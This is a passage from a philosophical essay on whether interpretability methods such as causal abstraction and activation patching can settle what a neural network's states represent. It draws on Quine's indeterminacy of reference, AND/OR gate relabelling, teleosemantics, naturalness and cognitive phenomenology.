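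t_k(N_k(b, x)) = A_k(b, t(x))

for every variable k, every input b and every patch x. In words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Nobody can check every case in a network of any size, so researchers usually try a random sample of patches and compare only the outputs. That gives the interchange intervention accuracy of the previous section.

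### The proof

We can relabel an explanation by choosing a one-to-one exchange p_j of the values of each variable j. For a yes-or-no variable, p_j either leaves 0 and 1 as they are or swaps them. The relabelling replaces each map t_j with p_j∘t_j, which applies t_j first and then p_j. It also replaces each mechanism f_j with p_j∘f_j∘p⁻¹, which undoes the exchanges on the incoming values, applies the old mechanism, and exchanges the result.

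1. The claim to prove is that in any run, with or without an intervention, each variable has the value p_j(a) in the new algorithm if it has the value a in the old one.
2. This is true of the inputs and of any variable that an intervention sets, because those values come straight from the new maps.
3. For the other variables, work forward from the inputs. If the claim holds for the variables that j depends on, the new mechanism turns their values back into the old ones, applies f_j to get a, and turns a into p_j(a). So the claim holds for j as well.
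4. The test for the new explanation is therefore p_k(t_k(N_k(b, x))) = p_k(A_k(b, t(x))). Since p_k never gives two different values the same replacement, this holds exactly when the old test, t_k(N_k(b, x)) = A_k(b, t(x)), holds.

Every patch that confirms or refutes one explanation does the same for the other. The two explanations are equally accurate, even if that accuracy is only 70%. They use the same units and the same number of variables, so a preference for small circuits doesn't favour either. The proof holds for networks of any size that perform any number of tasks. An algorithm with ten yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions that no intervention can tell apart.

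### AND or OR

The simplest example is an electronic gate with two inputs, whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes AND if high means 1 and low means 0, and OR if high means 0 and low means 1.

| Inputs | Output | High means 1 | High means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 1 = 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
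| High, low | Low | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 0 OR 1 = 1 |
| High, high | High | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 OR 0 = 0 |

Suppose a researcher starts with the inputs low and high, and overwrites the first with a high voltage. The output goes from low to high. Under the first reading, the input changed from 0 to 1 and AND predicts an output of 1, which is high. Under the second, the input changed from 1 to 0 and OR predicts an output of 0, which is also high. The recipe in the proof produces one reading from the other. AND is f(a, b) = ab, and the swap is p(a) = 1 − a, so

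p(f(p⁻¹(a), p⁻¹(b))) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

which is 1 when at least one of a and b is 1.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) trace this example to the engineer Ralph Slutz, who described a similar gate in about 1950. Their paper *The indeterminacy of computation* extends it beyond logic gates. Suppose a box outputs the sum of two voltages, so that 1 volt and 2 volts give 3 volts. The box adds if the voltages stand for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but if they stand for base-10 logarithms, it multiplies 10 by 100 to get 1,000. Here the exchange is p(a) = 10ᵃ, and the recipe turns addition into multiplication.

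For philosophers of computation, the main question is whether there is a fact about which function such a system computes. In their short introductory book *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) call computation indeterminate when a fixed physical system could be computing any of several functions and nothing settles which. Fresco and colleagues show that some functions avoid this indeterminacy. For example, swapping 0 and 1 throughout a NOT gate gives a NOT gate again. Such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows, making up 4 of the 16 functions of two yes-or-no inputs but only one in 65,536 of the functions of five.

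But the proof applies even to a NOT gate. Although the gate's mechanism stays the same after the swap, the maps change, so a high input that counted as 1 now counts as 0. If 1 means that a rabbit is present, a high input used to mean that there was a rabbit and now means that there is none.

Méloux and colleagues left these swaps out of their counts "to avoid trivial over-counting" by fixing a convention for which range of a unit's activations counts as 1. Otherwise, a reading with four inner gates could have appeared sixteen times in the total. The convention makes sense for counting rival algorithms, and by adopting it they conceded that no test they used could have picked out one of the sixteen.

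### Grouping and labelling

A second kind of choice looks similar but is easier to resolve. Fresco and colleagues describe a device, adapted from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, that works with low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The device computes AND if only high counts as 1, and OR if middle and high both count as 1.

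Exchanging labels one-to-one cannot turn one of these readings into the other, because the first groups the middle range with the low range and the second groups it with the high range. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022) therefore argue, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, that philosophers had treated two problems as one. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, places one at the level of vehicles and the other at the level of mathematical content.

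A researcher can deal with the grouping problem by using a more precise description. If one input is high and a patch raises the other from middle to high, the output rises from middle to high. Under the OR reading, this is no change, but a description with three values captures it and contains both simpler readings. There are still six ways to assign the three values to the three ranges, though, and the proof applies to all six.

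### Quine's proxy functions

Quine had used the same method on whole theories of the world. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite argument that evidence can't fix what words refer to. A proxy function is a one-to-one transformation of all the objects a theory is about. One of Quine's examples pairs each thing with the whole universe apart from that thing. Suppose "Tabitha", the name of a cat, now refers to the whole universe apart from Tabitha, and "is a cat" is now true of the whole universe apart from any one cat. "Tabitha is a cat" is still true. If q is the proxy function, every predicate P becomes P∘q⁻¹, which undoes q before applying P, just as every mechanism in the proof undoes the exchange before it computes its output.

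Quine argued that this relabelling leaves all the evidence unchanged. People still assent to "There's a rabbit" when a rabbit runs past, although "rabbit" now applies to enormous objects with a rabbit-shaped hole in them. He argued that the logical links between sentences also stay the same, because every term has changed its reference in the same way.

Exchanging rabbits for their parts isn't one-to-one, because a rabbit has many parts. This is why the rival interpreter of the counting experiments also had to reinterpret "same". The problem doesn't arise for contents about a whole scene, because *a rabbit is here* corresponds to exactly one content about parts, *an undetached rabbit part is here*.

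Quine also held that knowing more about the speaker's body would not help. On Taylor's (2016) reconstruction in *Quine on matters of fact*, there is no fact of the matter between two theories of translation exactly when they are physically equivalent, meaning that they fit all the same arrangements of fundamental physical states. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) points out that Quine can therefore say that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, that Smith's "rabbit" refers to cabbages, and that there is no relevant physical, physiological or behavioural difference between him and Smith.

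*Quine's Indeterminacy* points out that these three statements would be hard to reconcile if reference were a natural relation that we happen to be unable to observe. Quine instead thought that saying what a word refers to means choosing a manual of translation, and that another manual may fit the physical facts equally well.

The relabelling proof supports part of this claim. It covers a network's weights, its activations and the results of every possible patch. Quine's claim also covers the fields, the rabbits and the history that led to the speaker's present habits, which the proof does not address. A philosopher who thinks that a state refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to it can therefore accept the proof and still reject Quine's conclusion.

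### Is the exchange only a change of names?

An obvious objection to the AND and OR example is that writing 0 where someone else writes 1 is only a choice of notation, so nobody should expect an experiment to detect the difference. Some philosophers of computation take this view of relabelling in general.

In causal abstraction, a map t turns an activation x into a value such as 0 or 1, but the definition doesn't give that value a content. Someone must supply a dictionary d that pairs each value with a content, so that the content of x is d(t(x)). Suppose each input of the gate comes from a camera that sends a high voltage when a rabbit is in view. High voltage counts as 1, and d pairs 1 with *a rabbit is in view* and 0 with *no rabbit is in view*. The gate's output is 1 when both cameras have a rabbit in view.

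A researcher who swaps 0 and 1 can do either of two things with the dictionary.

- She can swap its entries too, replacing d with d∘p⁻¹. The content of x is then d(p⁻¹(p(t(x)))), which is d(t(x)) again. High still stands for a rabbit, though she now writes it as 0. The gate computes OR, and its output is 1 when at least one camera sees no rabbit. This is just another way of describing the same facts.
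- She can leave the dictionary alone. A high voltage now stands for *no rabbit is in view*. This is a new claim about the gate and almost certainly a false one, since the cameras send a high voltage when a rabbit is there.

The complaint is right about the first case but wrong about the second. No intervention can tell the two cases apart, because the equations that define causal abstraction contain t and f but not d. We can identify the second case using a photograph of a rabbit and some principle about how contents depend on what is in front of the camera.

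Exchanging *rabbit* for *undetached rabbit part* is even simpler, because it changes only the dictionary and leaves every map and mechanism unchanged. We hardly need the proof to see that patches can't detect it. Whether it changes more than names depends on whether the old and new entries are different contents. *A rabbit is in view* and *no rabbit is in view* differ even in coarse content, but *rabbit* and *undetached rabbit part* can differ only in fine content.

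There are two ways to avoid dictionaries altogether, and both have drawbacks. One is to identify a computation by its physical details, such as voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, which seems wrong. The other, which Shagrir favours, is to let the contents of the states determine which function the system computes. Fresco and colleagues note that this presupposes a theory of representation. It may be the right way to decide between AND and OR, but a researcher who wants to discover the contents by studying the computation can't use it, because she would need to know them already.

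### Do the inputs fix the contents?

A better objection is that we can't choose the dictionary arbitrarily. Nobody can decide that a photograph of a rabbit shows no rabbit. The photographs connect the first layer to the world, and the later layers are connected to it through the first, so every state gets its content from the inputs that lead to it.

This deals with many of the exchanges. Both sides of one dispute among philosophers of computation rely on something like it. Shagrir considers a single device that controls a robot arm in two settings. In one, the device receives high voltages and the arm moves if either of two sensors is on. In the other, it receives low voltages and the arm moves only if both are on. Shagrir describes the device as an OR gate in the first setting and an AND gate in the second, and thinks these interpretations explain the difference in movement. Frances Egan,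 whose account of computation he was criticising, answers in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference comes from the voltages the device receives. They disagree about what explains the movement, but both appeal to a difference between the two settings.

Fresco and colleagues recommend the same sort of evidence to neuroscientists. They believe that a locust neurone that helps the insect escape approaching objects can be described either as adding or as multiplying by adding logarithms. To choose between these descriptions, a scientist has to look beyond the neurone, for instance at neighbouring cells. If the cells that feed into it turned out to produce logarithms, that would be a good reason to say it multiplies.

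Rabbits and their undetached parts never differ in this way, so the inputs can't separate them, however we count contents. If we count coarsely, *a rabbit is here* and *an undetached rabbit part is here* are one content, because they are true in the same possible situations, and the two dictionaries are the same. If we count finely, they are two contents, but the inputs are connected to both in the same way and so give no reason to prefer either entry.

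The first half of the dilemma holds only for states about whole scenes. If a state applies to a particular thing, such as a rabbit's ear, the two contents differ even when we count coarsely. But the second half still holds, because the rival interpreter can reinterpret "same" so that the counts and tracks fit both contents.

The second half is less convincing for triangles. In the network modelled on Sober's machine, no input to the whole network separates *triangle* from *trilateral*, but open figures show that one of its components responds to angles and not to sides. A defender of internal methods can build on this.

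### Counting structure as part of content

The dilemma assumes that a dictionary can give a state any content that is true in the right scenes, however the network computes that state. A defender can reject this and hold, like the theories of structured meaning mentioned for triangles, that a state's content includes the way it is built from other contents. (She can also reject the assumption that inputs and interventions are all the evidence there is, and appeal to the network's training or to the idea that rabbits are a more natural kind of thing to represent, which the next section takes up.)

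Reynolds's argument against the proxy functions gives a reason to take structure seriously. Suppose the proxy function maps London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon and the moon to London. "London is foggy" then becomes, roughly, "The proxy of London is the proxy of a foggy place". Following a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, we can define the function so that the two sentences are true in exactly the same possible situations. But on a foggy day in London, someone who became convinced that Everest had never existed would still assent to the first sentence and no longer to the second. The second sentence also supports more inferences, such as that something is the proxy of London. So two sentences can be necessarily equivalent and still have different places in someone's thinking.

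Reynolds argues that this blocks Quine's argument, which needed the two translations to be equally good, but not that it proves the standard account of reference. The argument also suggests an experiment on networks. If a state's content involves a further item, altering the network's state for that item should make a difference.

Suppose unit r in an image network is active for rabbits. Unit q is active when the thing in view has distinct parts joined together, as a rabbit or a car does and a marble does not. Network 1 reports the value of r. Network 2 reports

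w = max(0, r + q − 1)

which is 1 only when both units are 1. Every rabbit has joined parts, so the two networks agree on every photograph. If the researcher sets q to 0 while a rabbit is in view, network 1 goes on reporting and network 2 stops. Pictures of cars and marbles show what q responds to, without any rabbits. On the view that structure counts, network 2 reports *a rabbit with joined parts is here* and network 1 reports something simpler, although no scene could make one report true and the other false. Photographs and patches together have separated two necessarily equivalent contents.

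The relabelling proof still applies to network 2, so a rival could change the dictionary for r, q and w together and keep every result. But q also has to work for cars and marbles, so the rival would have to reinterpret those too. If the rival offers to do that, the defender can reply, following Reynolds, that an argument meant to change someone's mind has to start from things that person accepts. The defender doesn't yet accept that the reinterpreted description is as good as the ordinary one.

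But this success concerns w, and we can still ask Quine's question about r. Does this simple unit represent rabbits or undetached rabbit parts? The defender might say that *undetached rabbit part* is a complex content, made from *rabbit*, *part* and *undetached*, and that r can't have it because r isn't built from states with those contents. That would leave *rabbit* as the content of r.

The weakness of this reply is that a simple expression can stand for something that another language describes with a phrase. English has the single word "foal" for a young horse, and "gavagai" is also one word. To exclude *undetached rabbit part*, the defender has to claim that a simple state can never refer to the things that the phrase "undetached rabbit part" picks out. Otherwise r could refer to them directly, without being built from anything, just as a child who hasn't yet learned "horse" may use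 "foal" to refer to young horses.

Quine's linguist relied on a similar assumption. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine calls it the maxim that a short expression probably refers to an "enduring and relatively homogeneous object, moving as a whole" against a contrasting background. He thought the maxim psychologically plausible but denied that it gave an objective basis for choosing "rabbit". Patching can't show that an image network's simple states follow the maxim, because patching gives the same result under both dictionaries.

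## Training history, natural properties and consciousness as further grounds

The relabelling proof leaves out how a network came to have its weights and what the world outside it is like. Some philosophers think such facts settle what a state represents. If they are right, a state could represent rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts even though no patch gives evidence for one over the other. That would leave open whether any experiment could show which one it represents.

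### What a state was selected for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept its owner's ancestors alive. Teleosemantics extends this idea to content. Roughly, a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it for tracking.

Dan Ryder applied the idea to rabbits in the discussion under Gualtiero's post. He granted that the visual system's object-tracking mechanism carries information about undetached object parts as well as about objects. But evolution selected it for tracking objects, he argued, because the most natural causal explanation of its success mentions objects and not their parts. In the same way, we say that protons attract electrons, and not that undetached parts of protons do. (The comparison is unlucky, since a proton owes its charge to the quarks inside it.)

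Ken Aizawa replied that correlated alternatives explain the selection just as well. A frog has cells that respond to small dark moving things, and it snaps at whatever activates them. The cells may represent flies, because flies fed the frog's ancestors. Or they may represent moving black dots, and snapping at those dots helped the ancestors survive because many of them were flies. Similarly, primate colour vision may represent fruit, or red roundish things that were often fruit.

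Ryder answered that an account of selection covers both the mechanism that uses the signal and the cells that produce it. The tongue mechanism helped frogs because it delivered food, and the cells helped because their activity matched the positions of little flying things. On this account, the signal represents little flying nutritious things. Aizawa then offered a human case. Suppose John's visual system responds to the symmetry of Jane's face, and this was useful because symmetry goes with reproductive fitness. A theory based on what was useful seems to imply that John's visual system represents fitness, although psychologists describe it as representing symmetry, a stand-in for fitness. Manolo Martínez defended the theory by pointing out that the philosopher Ruth Millikan, its best-known advocate, counts only the most proximate explanation of a state's usefulness, which need not mention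 reproduction.

All of Aizawa's alternatives can occur separately. For example, a pellet on a string is a moving dot but not a fly. Pete Mandik therefore asked Ryder about a harder case: how could rabbits and undetached rabbit parts differ in their causal powers when every experiment that includes one includes the other? Ryder replied that they are different things and so have different powers. A rabbit's liver reflects light differently from a rabbit, and one could build a scanner that reacts to any single part but not to all the parts going through together. Selection could then favour a state that tracks parts. Ryder thought such a history would be so strange that we should expect creatures to think of undetached rabbit parts only by combining *undetached*, *rabbit* and *part*.

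This deals with an ear or a liver, but not with all the parts of a rabbit, still joined, which was the candidate that survived the counting experiments. Ryder set that candidate aside because, he argued, a rabbit and all its joined parts are the same thing, which would leave nothing to separate. But many philosophers would object that a rabbit can survive losing an ear, whereas a collection that includes the ear cannot lose it and remain the same collection. Rabbit stages are also a problem for him, because at any moment the present stage reflects light exactly as the rabbit does.

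### What training rewards

A neural network has no ancestors in the frog's sense, but training plays a similar part by strengthening whatever lowers a measure of error. Suppose the last unit of an image network works like the rabbit probe, but with a single activation h, so that p = σ(wh + b). The mark y is again 1 for a photograph that shows a rabbit and 0 for any other. The measure of error, called the loss, is

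L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to the weight w, called the gradient, is (p − y)h. If p = 0.6, y = 1 and h = 0.9, the gradient is −0.36. Training moves the weight against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a step size. With a step size of 0.5, w rises by 0.18. Training also passes the error p − y back through the earlier layers and adjusts their weights by a similar rule.

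Describing the photograph as showing undetached rabbit parts instead of a rabbit does not change the training update. The mark is still 1, the gradient is still −0.36, and w still rises by 0.18. The same was true of the probe, a classifier that a researcher adds afterwards, but here it is true of every weight in the network. "Training strengthened this state because it was active when rabbits were present" and "training strengthened this state because it was active when undetached rabbit parts were present" both explain the same fall in the loss.

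Researchers who have a network's training data can change the data and retrain the network, whereas biologists can't rerun the frog's evolution with pellets in place of flies. If researchers retrained the wolf classifier with half of the wolves on grass and it stopped relying on snow, they would know that the link between snow and wolves in the original photographs had caused this reliance. Retraining can therefore show which of two separable things shaped a state. It can't do this for rabbits and their undetached parts, because no set of photographs contains one without the other.

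Even in the snow case, knowing what shaped the state doesn't quite tell us what it represents. Training rewarded the classifier for matching the label "wolf", and the classifier learned to do this by responding to snow. If we go by what the output was rewarded for, the state represents wolves and is mistaken about a husky in the snow. If we go by what activates it, the state represents snow and is correct, and the mistake comes in the step from snow to wolf. This is the same as Aizawa's dispute about the frog, except that here we have a complete record of the selection.

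Perhaps the network represents rabbits because the people who marked the photographs were asked to look for rabbits. If instructions are part of what fixes content, a network whose markers had been asked to look for undetached rabbit parts would represent something different, even though its weights and the result of every patch would be the same. Philosophers discuss a more extreme case called Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Most teleosemantic theories imply that its brain states represent nothing, at least at first, because they have no history. If a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained network, the resulting network would also lack a history, and no intervention on its states would reveal this.

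Ryder's case for objects therefore depends on his claim that one explanation of the selection is more natural than the other. He admitted that a critic could accuse him of assuming what he needed to prove with this claim. He replied that unless some ways of dividing up the world were more natural than others, a mind would have nothing objective to represent.

### Natural properties

A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue. But a grue emerald examined last year is green and a grue sapphire dug up in 2031 is blue, whereas any two green things match in colour. The philosopher David Lewis called properties like green more natural than properties like grue, and argued that this difference helps determine what words and thoughts are about. On his view, an interpretation has to fit the way people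 use a word, and among interpretations that fit equally well, the correct one assigns the most natural referents. Theodore Sider, who has developed the idea further, and others call such referents "reference magnets".

Rabbits do well by this standard because they resemble one another in size, shape and habits, and biologists can state generalisations about them. The undetached parts of rabbits include ears, livers, single hairs, the front half of the animal and everything except the tail, and these have little in common except that they are parts of rabbits. Since both candidates fit a network's behaviour perfectly, even a small difference in naturalness would favour rabbits.

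The difference in naturalness between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts may be very small. Lewis suggested measuring a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties, which are roughly those of fundamental physics. A definition of "rabbit" in terms of particles would be enormous. "Undetached rabbit part" needs only a few more words, such as "is joined to and part of something that is a rabbit". If the first definition took a million symbols, the second might take a million and twenty. Nobody has written out either definition, so it's also a guess that the shortest definition of "undetached rabbit part" contains the definition of "rabbit".

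Naturalness can't help determine what some states represent. In his main account of properties, Lewis identified a property with the class of all its possible instances. The scenes that contain a rabbit are exactly the scenes that contain an undetached rabbit part, so on that account *containing a rabbit* and *containing an undetached rabbit part* are one property, and it can't be more natural than itself. Naturalness can therefore help us choose between rabbits and their parts only for states that apply to particular things, such as a state that marks one region of an image as the object in question. For those states, Sider's version helps by extending naturalness to logical words such as "some". A rival interpretation that reads "the same" as *belongs to the same rabbit as* would then also be less natural for that reason.

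Rabbit stages are harder to exclude because each one looks like a rabbit and closely resembles other rabbit stages. Sider himself has defended the view that ordinary things such as people are momentary stages, so on his account "rabbit" may well refer to rabbit stages. In the discussion under Gualtiero's post, Adam Pautz said that Lewis conceded in a note that naturalness might not solve Quine's problem. Another contributor cited papers by John Hawthorne and J. R. G. Williams, both from 2007, as arguing that the problem remains unsolved.

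A researcher could not discover that reference follows naturalness by studying a network. The principle favours *rabbit* over *undetached rabbit part* for any network whose behaviour fits both, before anyone has looked inside. Two researchers could agree about every weight, patch and training photograph and still disagree about the principle, because their disagreement would be about what reference is. Daniel Weiskopf made a related complaint in the same discussion. He knew of no way to make progress on Quine's problem without very strong assumptions about which properties can enter into the relations that fix content, and he doubted that these assumptions were acceptable to someone trying to explain content in scientific terms.

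Ryder's defence also seems too quick, because one can accept that rabbits are a more natural kind than rabbit parts and still deny that a state must refer to the more natural kind. The English phrase "undetached rabbit part" refers to undetached rabbit parts, however unnatural they are. A defender will reply that fit with use outweighs naturalness here, since English speakers use this phrase differently from "rabbit". That is a reasonable answer for English, but Quine's rival translator claimed to preserve the use of both expressions.

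### Rankings of candidate meanings

Human learners do prefer "rabbit", whatever the metaphysics. The model of word learning by Blythe and colleagues shows how little preference is needed. On each occasion when the learner hears a word, the candidate meaning ranked m comes to mind with probability

a_m = c m^(−γ)

and the learner drops any candidate that fails to come to mind on some occasion. With c = 0.99 and γ = 0.01, the top wrong candidate comes to mind 99% of the time, and the one ranked a millionth still does so about 86% of the time. The learner considers infinitely many meanings on each occasion, on average. Yet the time needed is about ln ε / ln c occasions, where ε is the share of learners who have still not settled on the right meaning. For ε = 0.001 this comes to about 690. A ranking can be too flat, though. When the probabilities fall off only logarithmically, learning can take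 for ever, although this becomes apparent only with more than about 10¹⁸ candidates.

Blythe and colleagues suggest that strange meanings may be harmless because a more plausible one "shadows" them. Whenever "undetached rabbit part" comes to mind, so does "rabbit", so a learner who has eliminated "rabbit" has also eliminated "undetached rabbit part". This works when the word means something else, such as *white*, because the learner can eliminate "rabbit" on hearing the word used for a white cat. But when the word means *rabbit*, the learner never eliminates "rabbit", and can drop "undetached rabbit part" only because it once failed to come to mind, even though it was true of the scene on every occasion.

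The meaning a learner settles on therefore depends on the learner's own ranking of the candidates. In a second version of the model, even the right meaning sometimes fails to come to mind, and the learner keeps one guess at a time. When the guess fails, the learner switches to the candidate that has come to mind most often. This method succeeds as long as the right meaning comes to mind most often in the long run, even if that is less than half the time. A learner who used the same method on the same scenes but found parts more plausible than whole animals would conclude that the word means *undetached rabbit part*.

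For contents that can occur separately, researchers can use tests like the blue square to find out whether networks share the human ranking. There is evidence that the rankings differ. *Concept Alignment* describes image classifiers that changed their answers when someone altered a few pixels in a way no person would notice. It also describes representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. This might show that a network groups rabbits with hares, as people do. But it couldn't show whether the network groups pictures by their rabbits or by their undetached rabbit parts, because the groups would be the same. Asking a language model what "gavagai" means wouldn't help either, since it would probably answer "rabbit" because people write that.

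### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, who had raised the problem of undetached cow parts under Gualtiero's post, has since argued that there is no further fact to find. In her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she accepts that talk of representations picks out real causes of behaviour, but regards the contents that people assign to them as a gloss. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she claims that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always assign contents for pragmatic reasons.

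On this view, a researcher who says that a feature represents rabbits is giving readers a convenient way to think about when it will be active and what it will do. "Undetached rabbit parts" would convey the same thing more clumsily. The feature has no content apart from such descriptions, so patching hasn't missed any. Some descriptions are still better than others. For example, saying that the wolf classifier detects snow helps people anticipate its mistakes better than saying that it detects wolves.

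This fits the practice of interpretability well, but it leaves less for content to explain. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes Egan's gloss as a way of marketing research, subject only to pragmatic principles, and defends a role for content in explanation against it. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two halves of her position uneasy bedfellows. One difficulty is that researchers often pick out a vehicle by its supposed content. If they find a direction by training a probe for rabbits, what counts as the vehicle already depends on their interest in rabbits. This seems manageable, because they can then test the direction without mentioning rabbits, by patching it and measuring the output. Shagrir raises another difficulty. If there is no fact about whether a gate computes AND or OR, the computational description may also depend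 on interpretation, although it was supposed to be the realist part of Egan's account. He notes that she has yet to give her view of such cases.

Accepting that some contents are indeterminate need not mean accepting that all are. In the earlier discussion, Josh Weisberg asked what harm there would be in leaving some contents indeterminate, and suggested that the precision of language misleads us into expecting the same precision in minds. Aizawa replied that a theory could be excused for not distinguishing rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, but would still be wrong if it implied that John is thinking of food when he is thinking of pizza.

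Deflation is hardest to accept about one's own mind. Someone who labels a network's state *rabbit* seems to mean rabbits, and it's odd to suppose that their meaning rabbits is also only a convenient description that somebody else might give. Pautz found indeterminacy especially implausible for experience. He said that when he looks at a tomato, his experience represents it as round, not as having some deviant property that coincides with roundness in every object people are likely to meet.

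### What thinking feels like

Some philosophers think experience settles which of two contents a thought has when the two always occur together. Horgan and Tienson (2002) hold that what it is like to think that rabbits have tails differs from what it is like to think that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets". They conclude that a thought is plainly not indeterminate between the two.

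Horgan and Tienson reject the obvious reply that the two thoughts only sound different in the thinker's inner speech, because people often think without words. Someone who is cooking while deep in conversation may reach for a utensil in a closed cupboard, and there is something it is like to think that it is there. They also point to sentences that can be understood in two ways, such as "Visiting relatives can be boring", which may be about relatives who visit or about going to see them. The two readings feel different even though the sentence sounds the same. Philosophers use the term "cognitive phenomenology" for the supposed feeling of a thought beyond any images, sounds and emotions.

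In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Pautz reconstructs the argument that Horgan, Tienson and George Graham build on this. Slightly simplified, it goes as follows.

1. There are generally determinate facts about what we believe and mean.
2. Physical facts don't fix them.
3. If physical facts don't fix them, only cognitive phenomenology could.
4. Therefore, cognitive phenomenology fixes what we believe and mean.

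Step 3 implies that if an image network has no experiences, its states have no determinate content. There would be no fact about whether they represent rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. The argument doesn't show that networks lack experiences, so that has to be a separate premise.

Step 2, the premise about internal facts, is a stronger claim than the relabelling proof supports. The proof shows only that facts about weights, activations and patches leave the choice open, and Step 2 extends this to the surroundings, the training history and everything else physical. Pautz objects that there are many physicalist answers to Quine, and that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute each one nor give a general reason why all must fail.

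The step is also in tension with another of their claims. Horgan and Tienson argue that experience depends only on what happens inside the brain, so a brain kept alive in a vat could have exactly your experiences if its activity matched yours. Two brains that matched internally would then have the same experiences and, by the argument's conclusion, the same content fixed by those experiences. Internal facts would therefore settle that content, in the sense that it couldn't vary while they stayed the same. Step 2 can still be true only if experience is something over and above brain activity, tied to it by a law of nature. Graham, Horgan and Tienson acknowledge that their position may amount to dualism. If an experience is just a pattern of brain activity, then physical facts inside the head do fix content, and step 2 is false.

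Pautz has a separate objection to that second option. If the experience of thinking that two plus two equals four just is a certain brain state, then anyone in that state would have the thought. This would be so even if the state had no connection to counting or to perceiving groups of objects, or if it played the role in another brain that the state for "five plus five equals ten" plays in ours. He finds this absurd. The same objection could be made to identifying a thought with a pattern of activations, since researchers could copy the pattern into a network whose later layers used it for something else.

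Step 3 may be wrong too. Pautz thinks that all determinate content comes from sensory experience together with the functional facts about a person, and that no special feeling of thought is needed. He also notes that one could follow the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano and hold that facts about content are basic, depending on neither physical facts nor experience. A network without sensory experience would still lack determinate content on Pautz's view, but on Brentano's view, whether it has experiences would not decide whether its content is determinate.

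Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, find a gap in an earlier step of the argument. They say Horgan and Tienson show at most that two creatures with the same experiences share certain contents, not that creatures with different experiences, or none, must lack those contents. Blind people who received a camera's images as patterns of touch on their backs might share visual contents with the sighted. Even a "zombie", a creature physically like a human being but without experience, might share them. This step is decisive for networks, because a network's lack of experience shows that it lacks determinate content only if such content requires experience.

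One could strengthen the claim to say that content and experience always vary together. Bailey and Richards reply that there would then be no reason to say that experience fixes content rather than the reverse. They also doubt that experience has enough structure. Suppose that thinking of subsets, of rabbit tails and of undetached rabbit parts each has its own feeling. Two thoughts could then involve the same feelings but be true in different circumstances, such as the thought that undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets and the thought that there are subsets, rabbit tails and undetached rabbit parts. If the feelings do combine in a way that mirrors the thoughts, it seems more likely that they get this structure from the thoughts.

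The introspective evidence is also weaker than it looks. If two thoughts feel different, that shows they are distinct, but not that the first is about rabbits and the second about rabbit parts. A rival interpreter can accept the difference and still give each thought a deviant content. Horgan and Tienson would say that the ordinary content is part of the feeling, but this is the point in dispute.

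Pautz imagines a community like ours, with the same brains, behaviour and sensory experiences, but without cognitive phenomenology. Its philosophers would also say that their thoughts are obviously determinate, and on Horgan and Graham's account they would be wrong. A researcher would face the same difficulty with a language model that said it was thinking of rabbits and not of undetached rabbit parts. She could trace the states that produced the sentence and patch them until the sentence changed, but the same weights would produce the original sentence whether or not the model felt anything.
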